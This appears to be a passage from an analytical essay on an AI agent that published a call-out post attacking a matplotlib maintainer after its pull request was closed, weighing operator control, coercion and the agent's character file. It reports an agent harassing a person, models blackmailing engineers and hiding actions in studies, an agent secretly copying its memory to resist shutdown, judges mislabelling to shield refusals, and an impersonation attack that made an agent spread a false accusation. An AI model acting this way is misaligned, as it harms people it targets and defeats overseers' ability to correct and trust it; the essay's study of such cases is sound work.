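To support the idea that a human was posing as an AI agent, Shambaugh cited an early study from Tsinghua University. He wrote that it had estimated that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from humans masquerading as bots, which is not quite what the study found.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents posting on their own schedule from agents whose operators were prompting them. An agent on a heartbeat checks Moltbook at fixed intervals of four hours or more, so its posts should be fairly evenly spaced, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any time. Li measured the gaps between an account's successive posts and divided their standard deviation by their mean to get the coefficient of variation. For gaps of 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours, the coefficient is about 0.1. For gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14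 hours, the mean is the same but the coefficient is well above 1.

Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced and the rest as mixed. The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over fourteen days, but only 9,838 accounts had the five posts needed for a reliable figure. Of these, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed. Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, such as claims of consciousness and a joke religion about crustaceans, and found that none of them began with a clearly autonomous account.

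Shambaugh's 54% is evidently the 54.8%, the human-influenced share of the 5,387 accounts that Li could classify. Those accounts are less than 10% of all the agents in the data. The human-influenced share of activity could well be lower, since the autonomous accounts posted about twice as often. "Human-influenced" mostly means that a person prompted an agent, whereas Shambaugh used the figure as evidence for a human pretending to be an agent. He added that it was unclear which of the two the study had measured. If the figure supports either of his alternatives, it supports the one in which a person ordered an agent to attack.

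The figure also changed between versions. In a version dated 7 February, five days earlier, Li found only 36.8% of accounts to be human-influenced. That version covered fewer days and included accounts with as few as three posts. In it, Li also reported that irregular accounts more often had owners with no Twitter followers and showed more signs of human influence in their posts. Both associations supported the timing method, but neither holds up in the later version.

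That leaves a shutdown as the main check. A security breach forced Moltbook offline, and when the site returned on 3 February it had reset every agent's login. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall, and infers that people who were actively prompting their agents came back first. But the 36.9% comes from the earlier version, and the difference is much smaller against the later version's 54.8%. Li also contradicts this inference elsewhere in the paper, explaining a rise in regular accounts after the restart by saying that heartbeat agents needed no manual reconnection and resumed before the humans did. Li gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper's methods section are almost 68 hours apart.

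Li acknowledges that the method could not be tested on accounts known for certain to be autonomous or human-prompted, and warns that errors may remain because the work took under three weeks. The general idea is still sensible, but even a perfect version would be of limited use for judging a single post. The coefficient describes an account's habits, and one human order among dozens of scheduled posts would hardly change it. An operator could also write an order into the schedule, and the resulting posts would be perfectly regular. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which responds to other people's comments, can look irregular with no human involved.

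The operator's records would be much better evidence, because a complete log of messages to the agent would show whether anyone had asked for the attack. Shambaugh asked to see the history of the character file, but the operator published only a final version.

### Suggestions and impostors

The four meanings of "on its own" are harder to apply when a human did something short of giving an order. Jacobs, for example, said he "might have suggested" TomWikiAssist's blog post. Gizmodo concluded that the agent was performing personhood at its owner's behest, which goes further than Jacobs's remark. He may have suggested the post without deciding its content, and he did not say that he had asked the agent to name two editors or criticise them. If he did suggest it, he could expect the agent to write a post, and the post was likely to mention editors who had just blocked the agent.

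Jacobs also seems to have been following the dispute, given the change to the agent's code that The Wikipedian reports. So the agent may have made its edits with almost no supervision and written its blog post with much more. An agent's autonomy can vary within a week, so it makes more sense to assess the autonomy of each act than that of the agent as a whole.

In Case Study 11 of *Agents of Chaos*, a human who was not the operator gave a clear order. The researchers were testing whether agents would pass on judgements about a person's reputation. One of them, Natalie, pretended to be Chris, the owner of an agent named Ash. Several researchers had failed to impersonate an owner before one found a method that worked. Natalie told Ash that there was an emergency because someone called Haman Harasha was trying to harm Chris and all Jews. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain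 of the Book of Esther. Natalie instructed Ash to warn all its email contacts and to ask other agents to write about the matter on Moltbook.

Ash complied and emailed its full mailing list and other people, and within minutes several participants were asking Natalie about the urgent message. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but failed because of a temporary suspension unrelated to the experiment. Shapira and colleagues ran this test after the main two weeks and report a single attempt, so it shows that such an attack can work but not how often. In another test, an agent refused to spread a fake system announcement on a simulated Moltbook and kept refusing when they tried related tricks. The false emergency may have succeeded because it appeared to come from the owner.

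A human ordered the agent, Ash, to write the accusation against Haman Harasha, but Ash's real owner, Chris, neither ordered nor approved it. From Chris's point of view, Ash had acted without instructions. To recipients, the email would have looked like a warning that Chris had authorised. Any assessment of autonomy therefore has to establish whether a human gave the order and, if so, which human.

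Shambaugh's three possibilities don't include an outsider directing MJ Rathbun's attack, and nothing on the public record suggests that one did. But the agent did read comments from strangers, and people later filled its pages with attempts to inject instructions, according to a reader of The Shamblog.

### Whether autonomy matters to the target

Shambaugh has argued that the degree of autonomy matters less than people think. He wrote on The Shamblog that it "is interesting for safety researchers" but doesn't change what the case means for everyone else. In his view, personalised harassment is now inexpensive, effective and hard to trace, and if an agent can drift into an attack by itself, a person can easily produce one on purpose. A Wikipedia editor took a similar view of TomWikiAssist, seeing "no meaningful difference" between dealing with an agent and dealing with a human pretending to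 be one.

This seems right about the damage to a person's reputation. Readers see the same accusations whoever ordered them, and Wikipedia can block the account in either case. The argument about drift is also a good reason to take both kinds of attack seriously, though it doesn't follow that they are equally common.

But Shambaugh's own experience suggests that it matters to the target whether a human was behind the attack. He wrote that he had been unusually well prepared, partly because he already knew that the author was an AI agent and so did not read the post as the work of an obsessive human who might want to hurt him physically. That knowledge is reassuring only if no human ordered the attack. By his own estimate, there was a 20% chance that an anonymous person who knew his name had directed or approved it.

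Whether the operator ordered the attack also affects what the target can do. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account soon went inactive. A careless operator may well agree to such a request, while one who ordered the attack could ignore it or start another agent under a new name. Courts may also treat an operator who ordered a false accusation differently from one who never read it. An approval step could stop a post that the operator never wanted, but an operator who had ordered the attack would approve it.

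## Retaliation and whether the attack served a goal

Even if nobody ordered the attack on Shambaugh, it is unclear what the agent was doing when it wrote the post. People have called the post retaliation, blackmail and bullying, sometimes in the same article, but these words mean different things.

Retaliation means harming someone because of something they did, and the person retaliating need not expect to gain anything by it. Coercion means using harm, or the threat of it, to make someone do something, so it is pointless if the target cannot comply. Blackmail is coercion by a conditional threat, usually to reveal something damaging unless the target pays or obeys. The blackmailer has to withhold the information, because publishing it removes the threat. Protest is a public objection to a decision or rule, addressed to people who might change it. It may name whoever made the decision, but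 it doesn't depend on harming them.

By these definitions, the post was not blackmail. The agent published at once, offered no deal, and worked mostly from a public list of merged pull requests. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that blackmail by AI agents was "no longer a theoretical threat", but he described his own case as an attempt to shame him into accepting the agent's code, which would be coercion.

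This analysis assumes that an agent can have a goal. LawAI, a research institute, argues in a commentary on AI blackmail that one can explain a model's behaviour by its incentives without attributing true intentions to it. In this weaker sense, an attack served a goal if the agent would have been less likely to make it if the goal had been unattainable.

### The coercion reading

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, write that the agent published its post "to coerce him into reversing the decision". *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects incidents from public reports, likewise describes the post as a manipulative way to get code accepted. This reading needs three premises:

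- The agent aimed to get its code merged.
- A public attack could raise the chance of that.
- The agent attacked for that reason.

The agent clearly worked towards getting its code merged until Shambaugh closed the request. Its operator had told it to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests. In the attack, the agent argued at length that the code was good, in a passage preserved by Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI safety. It is less certain whether the agent still aimed to get the change merged after the closure. Rathbun listed four next steps in *Two Hours of War*, and reopening the request was not among them. The closest was to consider appealing to other maintainers if the gatekeeping continued.

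Public pressure sometimes changes a project's decisions, and this post did persuade people. Shambaugh estimated on The Shamblog that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. But those commenters couldn't merge anything, and insulting the maintainer who had closed the request was a poor way to get him to reopen it. The agent's model might still have predicted that the attack would help, since models sometimes predict badly. However, the agent had a better option in the appeal, which it wrote down the same day.

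The hardest premise to establish is that the agent attacked in order to get its code merged. The agent posted the link under the closed request, addressed to Shambaugh, and planned to watch whether he responded "or doubles down". This supports the premise, because someone who only wanted to hurt him would have had less reason to check whether he was changing his mind. The agent's wording counts against it. The agent called the post a "counterattack", told itself to "fight back", and recorded that it had made the attack "a permanent public record". If the record is permanent, Shambaugh could not have got rid of it by giving in. The agent's plan to build a case for AI contributor rights was a form of protest, since it concerned future decisions by other people.

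The apology is some evidence that the attack was not meant to coerce, though it is not decisive. According to Longterm Wiki's cached copy of *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), the agent wrote that the right response to a decision that feels wrong is to ask for clarification. It promised to read project policies before contributing and to keep its responses "focused on the work, not the people". It did not ask anyone to reconsider the code. The apology could still have been a tactic to let the agent keep contributing. But it also gives "review burden, community goals, and trust" as good reasons for limits on contributions, which are close to the reasons Shambaugh had given in the discussion. A model that mostly continues from its latest input would produce an angry post after a curt refusal and a contrite one after a patient explanation, with no plan connecting them.

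After the attack, the agent kept submitting code to other projects, and Shambaugh found no second attack. If the agent had adopted public attacks as a way to get code merged, it would probably have tried another, unless the backlash or its operator's advice to stop arguing deterred it.

*Scheming in the wild* describes another incident that looks much more like the pursuit of a goal. An agent that had lost access to the chat service Discord took over another agent's account and kept posting. This restored the access it had lost, whereas the post about Shambaugh could restore nothing unless he or another maintainer acted on it. The agent in the matplotlib case may still have been attempting coercion, but its words fit retaliation better, with some protest mixed in.

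### Call-out posts and a blog to fill

The agent may have been reproducing a common kind of post, with no strategy or grievance behind it. People publish many posts accusing a named person of abusing a position, and language models learn from them. The attack has the usual features of these posts: a heading about prejudice, the line "Let that sink in", a paragraph on what the author thinks "actually happened", and a closing "I know where I stand". A model given a refusal, a blog and a wronged narrator could write such a post because that is what usually comes next in the text it learned from.

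Imitation would also explain some of the evidence for coercion. People who write call-out posts often want to punish someone or force a change, and they send the link to their target. A model that imitates these posts will copy that behavior too, so the comment under the pull request is weaker evidence of a plan than it would be if a person had written it.

A more mundane explanation for the post is the operator's standing instruction, reprinted on The Shamblog, to blog often and "document engagement on GitHub". A closed pull request is engagement on GitHub, so a post about it was likely. But the instruction doesn't explain the hostility, because a post saying only that matplotlib reserves the issue for human beginners would also have followed it.

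The hostility may have come from the character file, which Shambaugh later thought "was primed for drama", as quoted by Slashdot. The blogging instruction, a combative character and imitation of a familiar kind of post would together explain nearly everything on the record without coercion, although this doesn't rule coercion out.

### The blackmail experiments of 2025

In laboratory tests, some models have used coercion to serve a goal. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the version of the main scenario that Anthropic first ran on Claude Opus 4. The model worked inside a fictional company and learned from company emails that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The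 researchers encouraged it to reflect on the long-term consequences of its responses. It could in effect either accept replacement or threaten to expose the affair.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert when they faced replacement and also had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans.

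The researchers also varied the pressure on the models. Aengus Lynch, a co-author, wrote in a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* that either of two factors was sufficient for blackmail: a conflict between the goals of the agent and its developers, or a threat to replace the agent or reduce its autonomy. So a model might blackmail someone over a goal even when its own survival was not at stake. The goal conflict is more relevant to matplotlib, because Shambaugh had threatened only to leave some code unmerged. The match is loose, though, since he was a stranger to the agent and had no say over its goals.

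These experiments provide direct evidence of purpose. LawAI quotes GPT-4.5's private reasoning from one run, in which the model wrote that it had to "persuade Kyle Johnson to postpone or stop the wipe" and then turned to using sensitive information about him. This is coercion, and the model named the concession it wanted before the threat. Nobody has published comparable reasoning from MJ Rathbun.

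The usual objection, which Anthropic raised first, is that the scenarios were contrived. Its researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually leave other options. They called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". Lynch had also gone through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to blackmail before trying those prompts on other companies' models. The 96% blackmail rate therefore comes from a scenario that researchers had tuned to produce blackmail, and it should not be applied to ordinary use. The objection applies less to the matplotlib case, where the agent attacked even though it could have appealed, asked a question or moved to another issue.

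*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals by AI systems, to the ape-language research of the 1960s and 1970s. It objects that many claims rest on anecdotes and that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions. It doesn't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. The criticism applies fully to the MJ Rathbun case, which is a single anecdote with no control.

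### Why Claude blackmailed, and how later models behave

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause of such behaviour in Anthropic's own models. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded it, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat and had no examples of an agent using tools. When the model was placed in an agent's role, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text about how AIs behave in stories.

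Two results support this. In a test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. And when researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. These results make it more believable that the matplotlib post was imitation, since the agent that wrote it also had its own name and character. But the agent was probably imitating something other than science fiction, because the post reads much more like a wronged contributor's complaint.

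Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original test, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. But a model can do well on the test and still misbehave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate fell close to zero after Anthropic trained it on scenes built like the test, yet Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being in a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

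The study also tested 14 models from six developers for new failures. One AI played the users and the surroundings while another, the target, did its job, usually over 20 runs per model. In one scenario, the target objected to an experiment and its managers overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with it in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Several other models also interfered but told the team.

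In the scenario closest to an agent going public after a refusal, the model being tested believed that its company was publishing a false safety result, and leadership told it to drop the matter. Seven of the 13 models sent confidential material outside the company, in a total of 9 of 260 runs (about 3.5%). Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three runs and the other six models in one each. In a case involving blackmail, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member.

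Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models, because they searched for failures and tuned the scenarios on particular models. The results do show that some models from mid-2026 would take action against a decision that didn't go their way, although they rarely took the dispute outside the company.

### Rerunning the rejection

The same study offers a good way to test whether behaviour serves a goal. The researchers gave an AI judge a transcript in which another model had refused an order, and asked whether that model had complied. The right answer was always no. One version of the prompt said that transcripts marked non-compliant would be used to train future models out of such refusals. Another version said the same about transcripts marked compliant. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time under the first version and 16.7% under the second.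 For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4% and 3.3%.

The transcripts were the same, so the difference came from the stated consequence. This shows that these judges were protecting something, even if their stated reasoning can't be trusted. Logs are less reliable evidence because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its output. Even so, a log from MJ Rathbun that included "if I shame him, he may reopen it" would be good evidence of coercion, while the absence of such a line would be weaker evidence against it.

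Researchers could test why the agent attacked by replaying the rejection to a copy of it on a closed network with a simulated GitHub. In half the runs, the closing comment would add that matplotlib had deleted the relevant code, so nobody could ever merge the change. If attacks became rarer, that would strongly support the view that the agent was trying to coerce the maintainers. If they continued at the same rate, the agent was not attacking to get its change merged. Removing the instruction to blog would show how much of the behaviour came from needing something to write about. Retaliation and imitation are harder to tell apart, but researchers could ask the agent to blog about a refusal that another agent had received. An equally venomous post would suggest that the agent's own grievance had little to do with the original attack.

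Twenty runs would not be enough, because an agent that attacked in 5% of cases would still have about a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of never attacking in those runs. The operator also switched between models and published only the final character file, so it may be impossible to copy the agent exactly.

Nobody appears to have published such a rerun. Lynch and colleagues wrote a scenario inspired by MJ Rathbun, but it tests how an agent responds to shutdown. The operator asks an OpenClaw agent running on Gemini to close its pull requests, write a last post and send a summary. The agent's instructions tell it to comply gracefully, but it backed up its memory files to a public blog repository and asked readers to copy them. When told to remove the backup, it took down the visible request and made a secret copy. An agent's response to shutdown is little evidence of how it would treat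 someone who turned down its code.

### How often refused agents attack

Coding agents often have their work rejected. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The projects merged 71% of them. Performance improvements, the kind of change MJ Rathbun offered, had the lowest merge rate, at 55%.

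Some of the unmerged requests may still have been open. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset but excluded open requests. Acceptance rates ranged from 55.0% for GitHub Copilot to 85.8% for OpenAI Codex, compared with 82.6% for humans. The paper's figures imply that about 7,300 requests from agents were rejected.

Maintainers also often reject pull requests without finding fault with the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found visible technical failures in only 126 of 353 rejected requests. Nakashima and colleagues read 654 rejections, including some of requests written by humans, and found that 67.9% came with no clear reason. Only one of the 545 ag
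 requests in that sample was rejected explicitly because an AI wrote the code. Such refusals have since become familiar enough that *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) has separate categories for breaches of a project's AI policy and for maintainers who oppose AI contributions on principle.

If agents generally attacked people who blocked their merges, maintainers would have noticed thousands of attacks. They have reported very few, which is strong evidence against a general tendency but much weaker evidence against a rare one. Nobody has reported searching all 7,300 rejections for attacks, and even a search that found none could not rule out a low rate. If each rejection leads to an attack with probability p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^7300, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/7,300, or one in 2,400. The search could therefore rule out rates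 above one in 2,400 with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

The full collection behind these studies holds 932,791 pull requests that agents made in the first seven months of 2025. If projects rejected them at the same rate as in the smaller set, about 23%, there were about 216,000 rejections. One attack per 2,400 rejections would make about 90 attacks, and a search of the smaller set could still find none.

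However, both numbers come from the wrong population. The data end on 1 August 2025, almost four months before the first version of OpenClaw. They cover coding tools such as Copilot and Codex, which don't normally come with a blog and standing instructions to post on it. Without somewhere to publish, an agent can hardly publish an attack, however it responds to a refusal. The rate among agents set up like MJ Rathbun could be far higher than one in 2,400, and these studies can't set an upper limit on it.

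## Character files and the persona an agent plays

MJ Rathbun differed from an ordinary coding tool mainly in its blog and its character file. The model had read the character file before it read Shambaugh's refusal.

### The default file and the released one

OpenClaw gives each new agent a default SOUL.md file. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reprints the default from an April release, which may differ slightly from the default in use in February. The Shamblog has the SOUL.md that MJ Rathbun's operator released.

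| Subject | Default file | Released file |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." | "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Opinions | "Have opinions." | "Have strong opinions." |
| Disagreement | "You're allowed to disagree" | "Don't stand down." |
| Public actions | "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." | Nothing |
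| Standing | "Remember you're a guest." | Nothing |
| Limits | Four boundaries, two of them on privacy and asking first | "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." |

The omissions from the released file may have mattered as much as the additions. The default SOUL.md has a section on boundaries, which the third-party *SOUL.md Guide* lists as one of the template's six standard parts, and the released file has none. A second default file, AGENTS.md, which Shapira and colleagues call the primary file governing an agent's behaviour, also includes a rule to ask before posting publicly. Shambaugh reprinted only SOUL.md, so it is unclear whether MJ Rathbun still had that rule. If it did, the operator's instruction "you respond, dont ask me" overrode it, at least for replies to comments.

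Much of the released file's brash tone seems to come from a prompt in OpenClaw's guide to character files. Users can paste this "Molty prompt" into a chat to make an agent rewrite its own SOUL.md. The released file repeats, in nearly the same words, the prompt's instructions to have strong opinions, always be brief, call things out and swear where it fits. The prompt's line "If I'm about to do something dumb, say so" appears in the file as "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so", a change a model might make when copying a user's request into its own file. Nobody has confirmed that the operator used this prompt. If they did, it could also explain the missing boundaries, because it includes an instruction to delete every rule that "sounds corporate".

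### The lines and the closed pull request

The character file opens by describing the agent as a god. An agent playing that role might take it as an insult when a maintainer closes its pull request, which a guest would see as routine. It would also presumably assume that its code is good, so the maintainer's character would seem the most likely reason for the refusal. The agent's post immediately gave that explanation.

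The instruction "Don't stand down" applies only "If you're right, you're right!" The agent had measured a 36% gain in speed, so it had some reason to think it was right about the code. But Shambaugh had closed the request because of who was doing the work, so the benchmark couldn't show that he was wrong. The line continues, "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you", which could lead the model to see a refusal as bullying. Still, it only recommends pushing back "when necessary", and the agent could have followed it by politely asking Shambaugh to reconsider.

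The "Champion Free Speech" line tells the agent to support the First Amendment, which restricts the American government, not the volunteers who run a software library. The blogger Theahura, quoted on The Shamblog, suspected that this line and the one about being a god had triggered the agent's behavior. The free speech line could have led the agent to see a closed request as censorship, and the agent did accuse Shambaugh of hiding other bots' comments. But its main complaints were about merit and prejudice, so this line probably influenced it less than the opening did.

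The rule against being an asshole should have prevented the post, but it is too vague to do so reliably, since people who write call-out posts rarely think they are the asshole. The ban on leaking private information didn't help either, because the agent worked mostly from public records. Under the default file, an agent should ask when in doubt about a public action, but "Everything else is fair game" lets it go ahead.

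Another line, "Call things out", seems to have been written for a private chat, where the person about to do something dumb is the agent's own user. MJ Rathbun, however, mostly dealt with strangers in public. OpenClaw's guide advises users whose agents post public replies to "make sure the tone still fits the room".

However, the agent did not follow the whole file. One of the file's rules is "Brevity is mandatory", but the attack was about 1,100 words long. Anyone who blames the file has to explain why the agent followed "Don't stand down" but ignored the lines about brevity and assholes.

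### How a file can drift

Both versions of the file end with an invitation for the agent to update it. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes such self-updating as central to OpenClaw's design. The framework loads the file at every session, so a sentence the model adds on Monday is part of its instructions on Tuesday, when it may add another. The changes can also reinforce one another, because a model that has just read "Don't stand down" is probably less likely to add a line about backing down gracefully.

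A small chance of an agent editing its character file in any one session adds up over many. An agent that wakes every thirty minutes has 480 sessions in ten days. If, for illustration, it had a 1% chance of editing the file in each session, it would make about five edits on average, and the chance of it making none would be 0.99^480, or about 0.8%.

Bau Lab gives an informal example on its page of a new agent that starts out generic but after a week has an email account, opinions about AI identity and "a running feud with its sibling agent".

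In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested self-editing more systematically. They let OpenClaw agents use Moltbook for 48 hours, with four models and three starting files that ranged from unconditional trust to strict verification. The more capable models rewrote their files, MiniMax-M2.1 most of all, while the less capable ones read the site without changing theirs. Agents that started with the strictest file mostly left it unchanged. An agent's file can therefore drift within two days, depending on the model and the starting text.

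The drift they found did not worsen behaviour on the one test they ran. They gave all four models the file that a MiniMax agent had rewritten and tried 30 prompt-injection attacks on each. The success rate fell from 3.3% to 0% for MiniMax-M2.1, from 36.7% to 33.3% for the larger Qwen3 model, from 23.3% to 13.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 53.3% to 33.3% for the smaller Qwen3. With 30 attacks per model, the first two changes amount to one attack each. The test also measured resistance to hidden commands, not fairness to people. A file that makes an agent more suspicious of strangers could help it resist hidden commands but make it treat people less fairly.

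### What an agent reads on Moltbook

The operator said MJ Rathbun had spent some time on Moltbook early on. An agent there can take in a lot of text. Wilson and colleagues' agent fetched the 25 newest posts in each of about 400 sessions over a week, or as many as 10,000 posts.

Much of this text is about agents themselves. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 361,605 posts by 47,241 agents over 23 days and identified a group of self-referential topics, such as AI identity. Liu and colleagues had an agent classify the 100 most popular posts, and it counted 34 about safety awareness and 12 about attacks, most often prompt injection. In random samples, an average of 12% of posts were about safety and 12.7% about attacks, so a batch of 25 new posts would include about three of each. An agent on Moltbook therefore reads a lot about strangers who want to manipulate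 it. It may also read criticism of human operators, which Yee and Sharma found in some threads, according to Wilson and colleagues.

But agents did not necessarily come up with this material themselves. Li concluded that humans had driven most of the site's viral stories, so if MJ Rathbun picked up hostile ideas on Moltbook, they may have come from a person. None of these studies measured whether reading the site makes an agent more hostile to people.

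### Who wrote the combative lines

Shambaugh described two ways the attack could have happened without the operator ordering it. Either the operator made the character file combative, or the agent did so by gradually editing it, perhaps influenced by Moltbook. Several things point to the operator. The misspellings "Your a" and "ammendment" suggest human writing, and the operator had a reason to play down their part. The file also includes an instruction to notify the user of any changes, yet the operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were introduced or modified. Shambaugh noted two points in favour of self-editing: many lines read like AI writing, and the operator described giving very little guidance.

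The Molty prompt weakens part of the case for drift, because pasting it in once could have produced most of the lines that read like AI writing. The main combative lines it doesn't explain are "Don't stand down", "Champion Free Speech", the opening and the rule about assholes. Two of these four contain mistakes that current models rarely make, so a person probably typed them, although a model can copy a misspelt request into its file. The source of "Don't stand down" is less clear, because its phrase "humans or AI" would suit an agent that had argued with other agents on Moltbook, but its curly apostrophes hint that someone pasted it in. Overall, the operator seems the more likely source of most of the combative wording that the prompt doesn't explain.

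The surviving record can't establish who wrote each line of the character file. The operator and the agent could both edit it, their edits would look the same, and the operator published only the final version, with no history. The agent's own account leaves the question open, since it wrote of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." Dated copies would show when each line appeared, and session logs would show whether the model had issued the command that wrote it.

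The two published copies also differ. The one in the agent's last post lacks the final several lines of the operator's copy, which include an invitation for the agent to change the file. If the shorter copy is accurate, the agent may have had less encouragement to edit itself than it seems.

### Why a few lines can change so much

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argued in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that it helps to think of a chatbot as playing a character. A language model learns to continue text by many kinds of writers. A prompt makes some of them more plausible than others, and the model continues the text as one of them might, without first settling on a single character.

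On this view, a character file works partly as a list of rules and partly as a set of clues. Self-praise, swearing, the First Amendment and a refusal to be bullied all suggest someone who argues on the internet, and such people often write long posts about those who have wronged them. That would explain how the agent could break its rule about brevity and still act in character. In symbols, the account amounts to

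P(attack | file) = Σ P(attack | character) × P(character | file)

where the sum runs over the characters the model might play. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a combative character attacks after 10% of refusals and no other character ever does. A file that raises the probability of the combative character from 1% to 30% raises the risk of an attack from 0.1% to 3%. The file would then have made an attack thirty times as likely, and yet 97% of refusals would still pass without one.

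Researchers have found traces of such characters in models' internal activity. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues gave two small open models pairs of opposite system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation), one encouraging a trait such as evil and one discouraging it. They recorded each model's internal activity as it answered the same questions under both prompts, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of the model's activity, which they called a persona vector. They then measured how far a range of other prompts moved the model in that direction before it wrote anything. This correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the trait appeared in the answer. The correlation came mostly from differences between kinds of prompt and was weaker among prompts of the same kind, so the method is better at detecting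 large changes of character than subtle ones.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues extended this work to many characters in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They found that characters differed mainly in how close they were to the model's usual role as an assistant. Pushing a model away from that role made it readier to adopt other identities, and conversations about the model's own nature tended to have a similar effect. Both versions of SOUL.md open with "You're not a chatbot", which may also push a model away from the assistant role. Reading many Moltbook posts on AI identity may do the same, but nobody appears to have measured either effect.

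Training can also change a model's character well outside the subject it was trained on. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class, even though the code was the same. The model seems to have taken on the character implied by secretly giving someone bad code. Liu and colleagues report that even 1–5% of bad data in training can make a model dishonest in other areas.

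This is only an analogy for MJ Rathbun, since training changes the model itself and a character file changes only its input. Wilson and colleagues provide more direct evidence about files from thirteen OpenClaw agents they ran on Moltbook for a week. Five of these used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in SOUL.md. An agent whose file described a contrarian used phrases such as "I disagree", "However" and "But" 32.7 times per 100 sentences, against 10.8 for the default. Another file, describing an oracle who speaks rarely, cut the average message from 92 words to 9.

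These effects are large, but the measure counts the word "but" in a friendly message as well as in an insult. The contrarian's file also forbade personal attacks. Each file had only one agent, so the study can't show how much two agents with the same file would differ by chance. The scheduled instruction also told these agents to engage according to their character. In a separate part of the study, agents with full autonomy to post scored about 6%, below the default, so freedom to post did not by itself make an agent argumentative.

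An agent also has to keep its character up, and Évelyne, a reader of *The Shamblog*, doubted that Claude Opus could do so for long. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) began with an agent called Paul, which ran on a customised OpenClaw setup with Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers first suspected that repeated heartbeats had weakened Paul's persona, but their experiments did not support this. They then compared agents that received the persona text on every turn with those that received it only at the start of a session. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenClaw normally inserts its workspace files on every turn, which should help a character like MJ Rathbun's last through a long run.

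### Does the file explain the attack?

The strongest reason to doubt that character files cause attacks is that many agents have similar ones. OpenClaw publishes the Molty prompt in its documentation, and even a research agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) has nearly the same lines about strong opinions and swearing, in a file it is not allowed to modify. If these lines were enough to cause attacks, there would probably be many more reports of attacks. But most of these agents may never have a stranger reject their work, and few are likely to have the lines about being a god or not standing down.

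As far as anyone knows, MJ Rathbun had much the same character file when it attacked a maintainer as when it submitted code to other projects and when it apologised. If so, the file can't by itself explain why the agent attacked that maintainer and no others. It could have made an attack more likely, and the wording of the refusal or chance could then have triggered this one.

The operator also switched between models and has not identified the one that wrote the post. Models behave differently when given the same file. With the default SOUL.md, Wilson and colleagues measured disagreement scores from 10.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That spread is smaller than the effect of the contrarian file, but large enough that the choice of model could have contributed.

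The released file may differ from the one the agent had on 11 February. Nobody can check it against the agent's machine, and the agent may have edited it in the six days before the operator came forward. Copies of the Molty prompt were circulating by 14 February. If the prompt wasn't available before the attack, some of the lines in the file that match it were probably added later.

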